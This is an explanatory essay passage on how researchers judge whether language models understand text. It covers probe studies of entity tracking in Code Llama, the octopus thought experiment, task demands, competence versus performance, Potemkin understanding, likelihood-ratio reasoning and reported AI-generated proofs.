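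The Othello experiments are a reason for some caution here, because linear probes failed there too until Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg trained them to classify pieces as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. Code Llama could likewise represent the contents of the boxes in a form that nobody has looked for. It also did poorly on the task, naming the exact contents of a box at most 23% of the time with the prompt used for the probes, and a model that tracked objects better might also represent them better. But if a model gathers facts only when asked, it may be similar to human readers, who also show little sign of tracking space without prompting.

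### Removing an object

To see how a model handles the removal of an object from a box, Tang and colleagues compared texts with and without a removal. An instruction like "Remove the apple from Box 1" made the model less likely to name the apple, relative to other objects in the text. The effect was weaker but still present when the question was about another box. Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters and Mistral with 7 billion, which had no special training on code, showed the same effect, so code training is probably not the cause.

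Probes found a "removed" tag in two places, at the name of the object and at the number of the box. The researchers erased each in turn, using the same kind of subtraction as in the three-number example. Erasing the tag at the object's name brought the object back into the model's answer. Erasing the tag at the box number had no effect, so the model did not use that tag even though a probe could read it.

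In "Remove the jar from Box 2", the model computes the activations for "jar" before it gets to "Box 2", so the tag on the jar can't depend on which box the instruction names. Instead, the tag marks the jar as gone from every box. The original boxes test could not reveal this because each object was in only one box, so removing it from that box did leave it in none.

From this mechanism, Tang and colleagues predicted three kinds of mistake and wrote 300 texts to test each:

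| Text | Question | Right answer includes |
|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. | What is in Box 3? | the hat |
| There is a pill in Box 0 and another in Box 3. Remove the pill from Box 0. | What is in Box 3? | the pill |
| The peach is in Box 1. Remove it, then put it in Box 0. | What is in Box 0? | the peach |

The failure rate is how often the model left the object out as if it were gone from everywhere. The researchers then took the failures, erased the tag at one layer and counted how often the object came back:

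| | Failures, 13 billion | Repaired | Failures, 70 billion | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hat removed from the wrong box | 84% | 66% | 49% | 59% |
| Same object in two boxes | 56% | 73% | 27% | 74% |
| Object removed, then put back | 62% | 24% | 1% | 50% |

Code Llama's failure rates are far above its usual error rate in ordinary texts with one removal, where it left out about 17% of the objects it should have named. A measurement inside the model predicted mistakes nobody had tested for, which supports the account more strongly than the probes alone do.

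The three tests are not equally convincing. An instruction to remove a hat from a box that doesn't contain it looks like a mistake, and a person might well take the hat out of Box 3 instead. The test with two pills is better because its text makes sense as written and allows only one right answer. In an everyday version, Nadia has a pen in her drawer and another in her bag, and throws away the one in the drawer. A model with this mechanism might leave out the pen when asked what is in the bag.

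The peach counts partly against the account. A tag that ignores the order of events should have caused trouble for Llama 3.1 as well, but the model failed only 1% of the time, or in about three texts. It must have taken some account of the peach's return. (The 50% repair rate in that row rests on those few texts and means very little.)

The repair would lower Code Llama's failure rates only to about 29%, 15% and 47%, even at the layer where it worked best. It helped least with the peach, where the model also has to work out which instruction came last. Developers also couldn't erase the tag all the time, because the model needs it to get ordinary removals right.

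### Writing the record down

If a model doesn't keep a running record internally, it can still write one. Once it has written "Box 1 now contains the peach and the watch", it can start the next step or find the answer from that line instead of combining all the earlier moves. This fits the earlier result that models that wrote out the complete state after every step did far better than those that wrote a narration of similar length, which gives the model more events to combine.

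Tang and colleagues suggest a related reason. The more precise tag, at the box number, fades as the text gets longer, and written reasoning breaks the task into shorter stretches. They also cite theoretical work on a limit set by the number of layers. A model processes each word through a fixed number of layers, and a long chain of changes may need more steps than that. Each word of written reasoning gives the model another pass through all the layers. Tang and colleagues did not measure models during written reasoning, so these explanations remain untested.

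Code Llama dates from 2023 and the other two models from 2024, and all three are smaller than the leading models of late 2026. Results also varied with the prompt and the size of the model. Adding two worked examples to the prompt changed how removal affected other objects in some models, and the failure rate for the peach was 62% in the 13-billion-parameter model but 1% in the 70-billion-parameter one. Newer models may well handle the two pills correctly, which anyone can check by asking them. To find out whether they do so with a running record or a better way of gathering facts, researchers would again need access to the models' activations, which companies do not publish for their strongest models.

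## What a right or wrong answer shows about understanding

Suppose a model reads the story in which Nadia moves her passport to the suitcase, and answers that the passport is in the drawer. Researchers have offered at least five explanations for mistakes like this. Each predicts something different about the model's other answers, so asking the model more questions can help to choose between them.

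| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The model has learned which words go together but has no record of events | Rewording the question doesn't help, and small changes to the story cause new mistakes |
| The model is good at language but poor at reasoning | Its grammar stays correct while its answers about places, causes and numbers all suffer |
| The model has the relevant knowledge but didn't use it | A hint brings the right answer |
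| The test asked in a way the model can't handle | A simpler format brings the right answer, especially from small models |
| The model processed the text superficially, as people often do | People make the same mistake with the same story |

More than one of these can be true of the same model, and different mistakes can have different causes.

### The octopus and the perfect predictor

The best-known argument that text alone can't teach meaning comes from *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.) *To Dissect an Octopus* traces the dispute to a blog post and a long Twitter discussion in 2018.

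In Bender and Koller's story, two people live on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and starts with no English, but it learns which messages tend to follow which. It later cuts the cable and answers one islander in the other's place. Small talk goes well. When the islander describes a new catapult for throwing coconuts, the octopus can reply that the catapult sounds like a great idea. Then a bear attacks the islander, who has only some sticks and asks what to do with them. The octopus doesn't know what a bear or a stick is, so it can't work out a useful answer.

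Bender and Koller define meaning as the link between an expression and what the speaker intends to convey, which is usually about something outside language. The octopus in their thought experiment receives only expressions, and they conclude that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning, however much text it gets. Marcus's claim that GPT-2 has no internal model of the world is narrower, because it concerns only what one kind of program had learned.

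Bender and Koller claim that their octopus doesn't know what "bear" refers to. This is a claim about meaning, so no number of right answers could refute it. They also predict that the octopus will be useless in a new situation, and this behavioural prediction has held up poorly. The octopus had only two people's messages to learn from, while a language model has a great deal of what people have written about bears, sticks and emergencies, and current chat assistants can give sensible advice about all three.

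Neither part predicts a mistake about Nadia's passport. A reader has to know that "moved it to" changes where something is, but doesn't need to know what a passport looks like. Drożdż and Heilbron's models located a "kel" about as well as a key, and Othello-GPT developed a usable record of the board from lists of moves alone. Tracking positions in a game does seem different from knowing what a disc is, as Bender and Koller could reply, but most failures on story questions are failures to track positions.

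Sutskever takes nearly the opposite view. He expanded on his claim about perfect prediction in a March 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, saying that "predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality" that produced that token. He accepted that this is statistics, but argued that a model can't get the statistics of text right without learning about the people and events behind the text.

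Whether a model must keep track of objects to predict text well depends on what "well" means. In the 60-word passage about Nadia, losing track of the passport raised a model's average loss by only 0.022 nats per word, so a model can predict text very well and still make this mistake. If "well" means giving the right word whenever it depends on an object's location, in every possible story, then the claim is close to true by definition, because the model would pass any test of entity tracking. But training only rewards prediction on the texts in the training data. The taxi model trained on shortest routes predicted those routes almost perfectly, yet showed little sign of having learned a map.

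A traditional objection in philosophy is that a big enough table of memorised answers would also predict perfectly while understanding nothing. Such a table is impossible in practice. If a passport moves ten times among twenty places, there are

20¹⁰ ≈ 10¹³

possible stories, or ten trillion. At six words per move, writing them all out would take hundreds of trillions of words, far more than any model trains on. A model that gets new stories of this kind right must therefore be using some rule. The rule could still be a shortcut, since always naming the last place mentioned would work for all ten trillion.

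Sutskever said in Patel's later interview, *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". This is consistent with his claim about perfect prediction, but it means we can infer little from that claim about the models we have.

### Language without thought

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and Tenenbaum, 2023) divides linguistic ability into formal competence, which is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, and functional competence, which is understanding and using language in the world. It found models surprisingly good at formal competence but "spotty" at functional competence.

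The distinction between language and thought in these models is based on the human brain, where the two rely on different mechanisms. *Large Language Models* (2023) describes the example of people with aphasia, who can lose much of their grammar and still solve logic puzzles, compose music and reason about what others are thinking. If people can still think after losing language, it shouldn't be surprising that a machine can use language without much thought. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) discusses a proposal that models would reason better if the two abilities were as separate inside them as they are in the brain.

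The distinction describes GPT-2 very well, since its answers were often the right kind of answer but still incorrect. But it doesn't predict which story question a model will fail, because functional competence covers formal reasoning, other people's intentions, situation models and much else. The models that Li and colleagues tested were much better at identifying that nobody can carry a sofa home than that the car has to be at the car wash, though both take functional competence.

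The idea that models have knowledge they don't use better explains the answers to these questions, since a hint about the couch's weight helped weaker models more than a clause about its cover did. For the passport story, similar evidence would come from a linear probe that decodes "suitcase" from the activations of a model that answers "drawer", provided the model can use the information the probe decodes.

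### Good enough for people

People also misread simple sentences. In *Good-Enough Representations in Language Comprehension* (2002), Fernanda Ferreira, Karl Bailey and Vittoria Ferraro review the evidence and argue that readers often settle for an interpretation that is good enough for their purpose. In one well-known kind of experiment, people read a sentence such as "While Anna dressed the baby played in the crib" and then answer whether Anna dressed the baby. Many say yes. Grammatically, Anna dressed herself, but readers first take "the baby" as the object of "dressed", and many keep that interpretation even after the rest of the sentence has ruled it out.

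A model that leaves Nadia's passport in the drawer makes a similar mistake, because it keeps an early fact after a later correction. Other mistakes fit this explanation too. In Rapidata's poll, more than a quarter of people chose to walk to the car wash. Language models have also fallen for trick questions designed for people, such as one from a study by Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski: a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat, so how much is the coat? The tempting answer is $3 and the right one is $1.50. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, found that larger base models strongly preferred the tempting answers to such questions. Smaller models slightly preferred the right answer to the tempting one, but were more likely to give some other answer.

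Superficial reading can't explain every mistake. Code Llama left out one pill because someone had removed another pill from a different box. Few people would make that mistake, though nobody has tested this.

### When the test gets in the way

Psychologists have long known that a small child may fail a test because the instructions are confusing or there is too much to remember. They call these extra difficulties task demands. Hu and Frank mainly asked whether task demands also hide what language models can do, and whether they affect weaker models more.

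They tested 13 base models, with between 1 and 70 billion parameters, on four abilities. Each ability had a demanding test and a less demanding one:

| Ability | Demanding test | Less demanding test |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing a pattern of digits | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of given answers |
| Resisting a tempting wrong answer | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of two answers |
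| Predicting the last word of a passage | Ask which word is most likely to come next | Measure the word's probability directly |
| Recognising a grammatical sentence | Ask which of two sentences is more correct | Compare the two sentences' probabilities |

Models generally did worse on the demanding tests, and small models' scores dropped more than large models' scores. The link between model size and this drop was statistically significant for every ability except resisting tempting answers, but in the Pythia family it was weak or absent for three of the four abilities. Hu and Frank also tested one model, OLMo with 7 billion parameters, at ten points during its training, and its abilities showed earlier on the less demanding tests.

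A wrong answer from a small base model may show only that it can't handle the question format. In Hu and Frank's results, this explanation gets weaker as models grow, and it is a poor one for the leading chat assistants of 2026, which developers have trained extensively to answer questions. A less demanding test can make a model look better than it is. In the implicit version of the tidying stories, a model could often pass by preferring a place that the story had mentioned, without tracking anything.

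### Competence and performance

The argument about test formats rests on a distinction that the linguist Noam Chomsky introduced in 1965 between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does on a given occasion. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives the example of a native English speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday". The speaker knows the past tense of "swim" but failed to use it, whereas an English speaker who doesn't understand Mandarin lacks the knowledge.

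When a subject fails a task, psychologists can often find out whether it lacks the ability being tested by removing other obstacles to success. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they may just have poor control of their hands. When researchers show babies objects that seem to float, the babies stare longer, which suggests that they expected the objects to fall. Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees can't make the sounds of English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar.

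Firestone wants comparisons between people and machines to meet the same standard. Researchers can give machines a human limitation, give people a machine's limitation, or design a suitable version of the task for each. Most of his examples involve recognising images, but the standard also applies to the tidying stories, where letting people look back at the text would give them an advantage the models already had.

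Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, argue that researchers apply the distinction between performance and competence unfairly. Researchers look for shortcuts that could explain a model's success without competence, but rarely for obstacles that could explain its failure despite competence. With people, they look for both. Millière and Rathkopf think this difference comes from a reasonable wish not to treat models as human, but they call it a bias too.

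One study found that in sentences with several nested clauses, people matched verbs to distant subjects better than language models did. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models had received none. Andrew Lampinen later put a few worked examples in the models' prompts, and the models did as well as people or better.

A model can also answer wrongly because it does too little computation. In one experiment, a model had to fill a gap in a sentence about someone who puts glow sticks in jars and has to get larger jars because something was too big. The researchers could choose how many times the model passed its internal state through the same layers. With the same parameters and the same question, the model preferred "jars" after a few passes and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more.

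A third obstacle is that a network can learn a general method for a task and still give wrong answers because memorised ones interfere with the method. This interference might explain why Claude chose the chest in the story about Adu's flower while calling the story a classic false-belief task, though nobody has checked.

Millière and Rathkopf also object to dismissing a model's success because its method differs from people's. A table of memorised sums wouldn't count as competence in addition, but a general procedure would, even if no person adds that way. By this standard, a model that keeps no running record could still be competent at entity tracking if its way of searching the text works for any story. Tang and colleagues' models fail this standard because their method goes wrong when two boxes contain the same kind of object.

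A related bias is to compare machines with an idealised person. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls this "anthropofabulation", a term the philosopher Cameron Buckner coined in 2013. Jordan and colleagues risk this bias because they believe, without having tested it, that people would find their text adventure trivial.

The charge of a double standard seems largely fair for the period up to about 2022. GPT-3's answer about the clothes is a good example of a failure that showed little about its competence. But anyone can explain away any failure by supposing an obstacle, and then no result would count against a model. Such explanations should therefore be tested by removing the supposed obstacle, which should lead to the right answer if the obstacle caused the failure. Kosinski's suggestion that the models didn't understand transparency failed this test, because explaining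 transparency to GPT-4 made no difference.

### Potemkin understanding

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, agree that we can't judge models as we judge people, but they reach almost the opposite conclusion. They think that judging models this way usually makes them look too good.

An exam can only ask a few of the possible questions about a subject. It works for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a question or two will expose the error. Mancoridis and colleagues call a minimal set of questions that only a person who understands the concept could answer correctly a keystone. Formally, an interpretation of a concept is a function f that labels each possible example as valid or not,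 and f* is the correct one. A set of examples S is a keystone if, for every interpretation f that a person might have,

f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S implies f = f*

Passing an exam may not show that a model understands a concept, because the model might interpret the concept in a way no person would and still answer correctly. Researchers call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend. *Performance and Competence* reports a similar argument from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, that a machine's success at one sophisticated task doesn't show the general competence it would show in a person.

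Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. The researchers then had them use the concepts they had defined correctly, by classifying examples, writing new ones and editing old ones. They report "potemkin rates" of 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 each for writing and editing. The models got about 27% of the classifications wrong, and the researchers doubled that error rate so that 1 would mean guessing.

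In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then, when asked, recognised that it didn't rhyme. A person who could give that explanation would hardly do this. (Rhyme depends on sound, so a model that works with text may have an excuse here.)

The study didn't test people, which is an important gap. Its argument depends on the assumption that someone who can define a concept can also use it, and the researchers support this only with examples of mistakes that they think no such person would make. The assumption may hold for rhyme, but the psychology questions asked whether Reddit posts showed particular biases, with experts' judgments as the correct answers. Plenty of people who can define the sunk cost fallacy would disagree with an expert about whether a Reddit post shows it.

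The definition also doesn't allow for slips. If a poet who knows what a haiku is miscounts one line, the poet's f differs from f* for that poem. We must then either say that the poet has potemkin understanding too or excuse the slip as a failure of performance. If we excuse the poet, Millière and Rathkopf would ask why we don't excuse the model. A good answer would be that the model's errors are far more frequent, but to show that, we would again need a human error rate.

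Mancoridis and colleagues also used an automatic test. When a model answered a standard exam question correctly, it had to write five related questions, answer them, and grade the answers. It also graded answers that it had made slightly wrong on purpose. The grade differed from the expected one about 31% of the time, which the researchers double to get a rate of 0.62. They describe this as a lower bound, since a model can also approve its own mistakes. But some of the answers meant to be wrong may have been right, which would be a different kind of failure.

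A simpler version of the test asked a model to write an example of a concept and then judge whether the example fit. The models rank very differently on the two tests, so the tests probably aren't both good measures of understanding. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet contradicted themselves most often on the simpler test, with scores of 0.64 and 0.61, but were among the best three of nine models on the other. Gemini 2.0 had one of the better scores on the simpler test, 0.09, and the worst on the other, 0.86.

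The warning about exams also applies to story questions. When a person correctly answers one question about a false belief or a car wash, that is strong evidence that they can answer the next. This inference failed for Llama-2 in Vafa and colleagues' soccer example, where the model located Claire but then could not locate Alice.

### How much one answer is worth

The likelihood ratio helps clarify these disputes. It is the probability of an answer if the model has the ability, divided by the probability of the same answer if it doesn't. The figures below are invented for illustration.

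Suppose that one model takes account of where the car has to be, and another has simply learned to say "drive". Each recommends driving to the car wash with probability 0.95. The likelihood ratio for a right answer is

0.95 / 0.95 = 1

so the answer is no evidence at all. Repeating the question a hundred times wouldn't help.

Now add the other half of a minimal pair, a trip to the same place to buy a gift card. The model that takes account of the car recommends walking with probability 0.90, and the one that always says "drive" does so with probability 0.05. If both answers are right, the ratio is

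(0.95 × 0.90) / (0.95 × 0.05) = 18

Someone who had given the model a one in ten chance of having the ability should now give it a chance of two in three. If the model says "drive" both times, the evidence favours the habit by (0.95 × 0.95) / (0.95 × 0.10), or 9.5 to 1. (Multiplying like this assumes that, for a given model, one answer doesn't affect the chance of the other.)

The ratio of 18 applies only to these two possibilities. It is not evidence against a third model that recommends driving unless a question mentions buying something, which would get both halves right. Ruling out this third model takes another question, such as one about buying new tyres and having them fitted, where the right answer is to drive.

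By the same arithmetic, the models' correct definitions in the Potemkin study were weak evidence of understanding. Suppose the models could properly use half of the concepts. They defined 94.2% of all the concepts correctly, so even if every wrong definition came from the other half, they would have defined 88.4% of that half correctly. A correct definition would then be at most 1.13 times (1 / 0.884) as likely when a model understood the concept as when it didn't.

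In the passport example, a model that tracks objects is wrong 5% of the time and one that doesn't is wrong 75% of the time, so a wrong answer is 15 times as likely if the model doesn't track objects. Now suppose the test's format confuses small models so much that even one that tracks objects is wrong 60% of the time, while one that doesn't is still wrong 75% of the time. A wrong answer is then only 1.25 times as likely without tracking, which makes it much weaker evidence. People who disagree about what a failure shows are often disagreeing about how frequently a competent model would fail the same test, and Hu and Frank's method is a way to find out.

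### Hard proofs and easy questions

Any explanation of the failures also has to account for what models do well. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, improving even slightly on a standard method's approximations is as hard as solving a class of problems thought to have no efficient solution. Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that the proof comes with a certificate from Lean, a program that checks every step. There was no published proof to copy. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), three computer scientists had been rushing to publish their own milestone before the rumoured AI proof appeared.

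A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, with 17.4 million lines of Lean code, followed six weeks later. The title of Aaronson (2026), *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, borrows "stochastic parrots", a dismissive name for language models, from a 2021 paper that Bender co-wrote. Aaronson meant the title ironically, but many readers didn't realize this.

These proofs are hard to explain if models only know which words go together. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, found that the proof introduces a "completely new bizarre code". A long proof also requires a form of entity tracking, since each symbol has to keep its meaning and each assumption applies only in certain places. If a system lost track of these the way GPT-2 lost track of the keys, Lean would reject its proof.

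The division between language and thought also fits this case poorly, because formal reasoning was supposed to be a weakness of language models. Moshkovitz described the paper as "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help", with irrelevant citations and results from earlier work used without explanation. The model's proof was right but badly written, which is not quite the reverse of GPT-2's pleasant but wrong sentences in 2019, because the problem was with explaining the proof to a reader, which belongs to functional competence, and not with the grammar.

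Moshkovitz asked an AI model called Astra for two of the paper's central claims, and it assembled them from statements scattered throughout the text. This task resembles following a long story more than anything in the proof does, and the models of early 2025 were poor at it.

Such systems can coexist with models that recommend walking to the car wash partly because they are mostly different models. The car-wash failures come from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and newer models have caught up with people on SimpleBench. But the combination of advanced ability and basic failure is not new. In 2020, Firestone mentioned a machine that could solve college-level maths problems but couldn't add up seven ones.

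A proof checker also changes what a success means. Imagine a system that finds a valid proof in only one attempt out of a hundred. If it makes 500 independent attempts and Lean rejects the bad ones, its chance of finding at least one valid proof is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993

Lean can check a proof without being given the answer in advance, unlike the reporter who picked GPT-2's best replies, so the proof is a real achievement of the whole system. But it is weak evidence of how reliable a single unchecked answer would be, such as the one somebody gets when asking about a car wash.

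Apart from difficulty, the tasks also differ in whether they state every necessary fact. Lean accepts a step in a proof only if everything it depends on is written down or already proved, whereas the car-wash question leaves out the one fact that matters. A model could be excellent at following stated facts through thousands of steps and still be poor at noticing an unstated one. Both kinds of evidence therefore best fit explanations in which a model has an ability but doesn't always use it, either because it processed the question superficially or because nothing in the wording prompted it to use the relevant knowledge. If these explanations are right, the remaining mistakes should cluster where a question seems too easy to need checking. Researchers could test this by giving the same model hard questions with every fact stated and easy ones with a fact left out.
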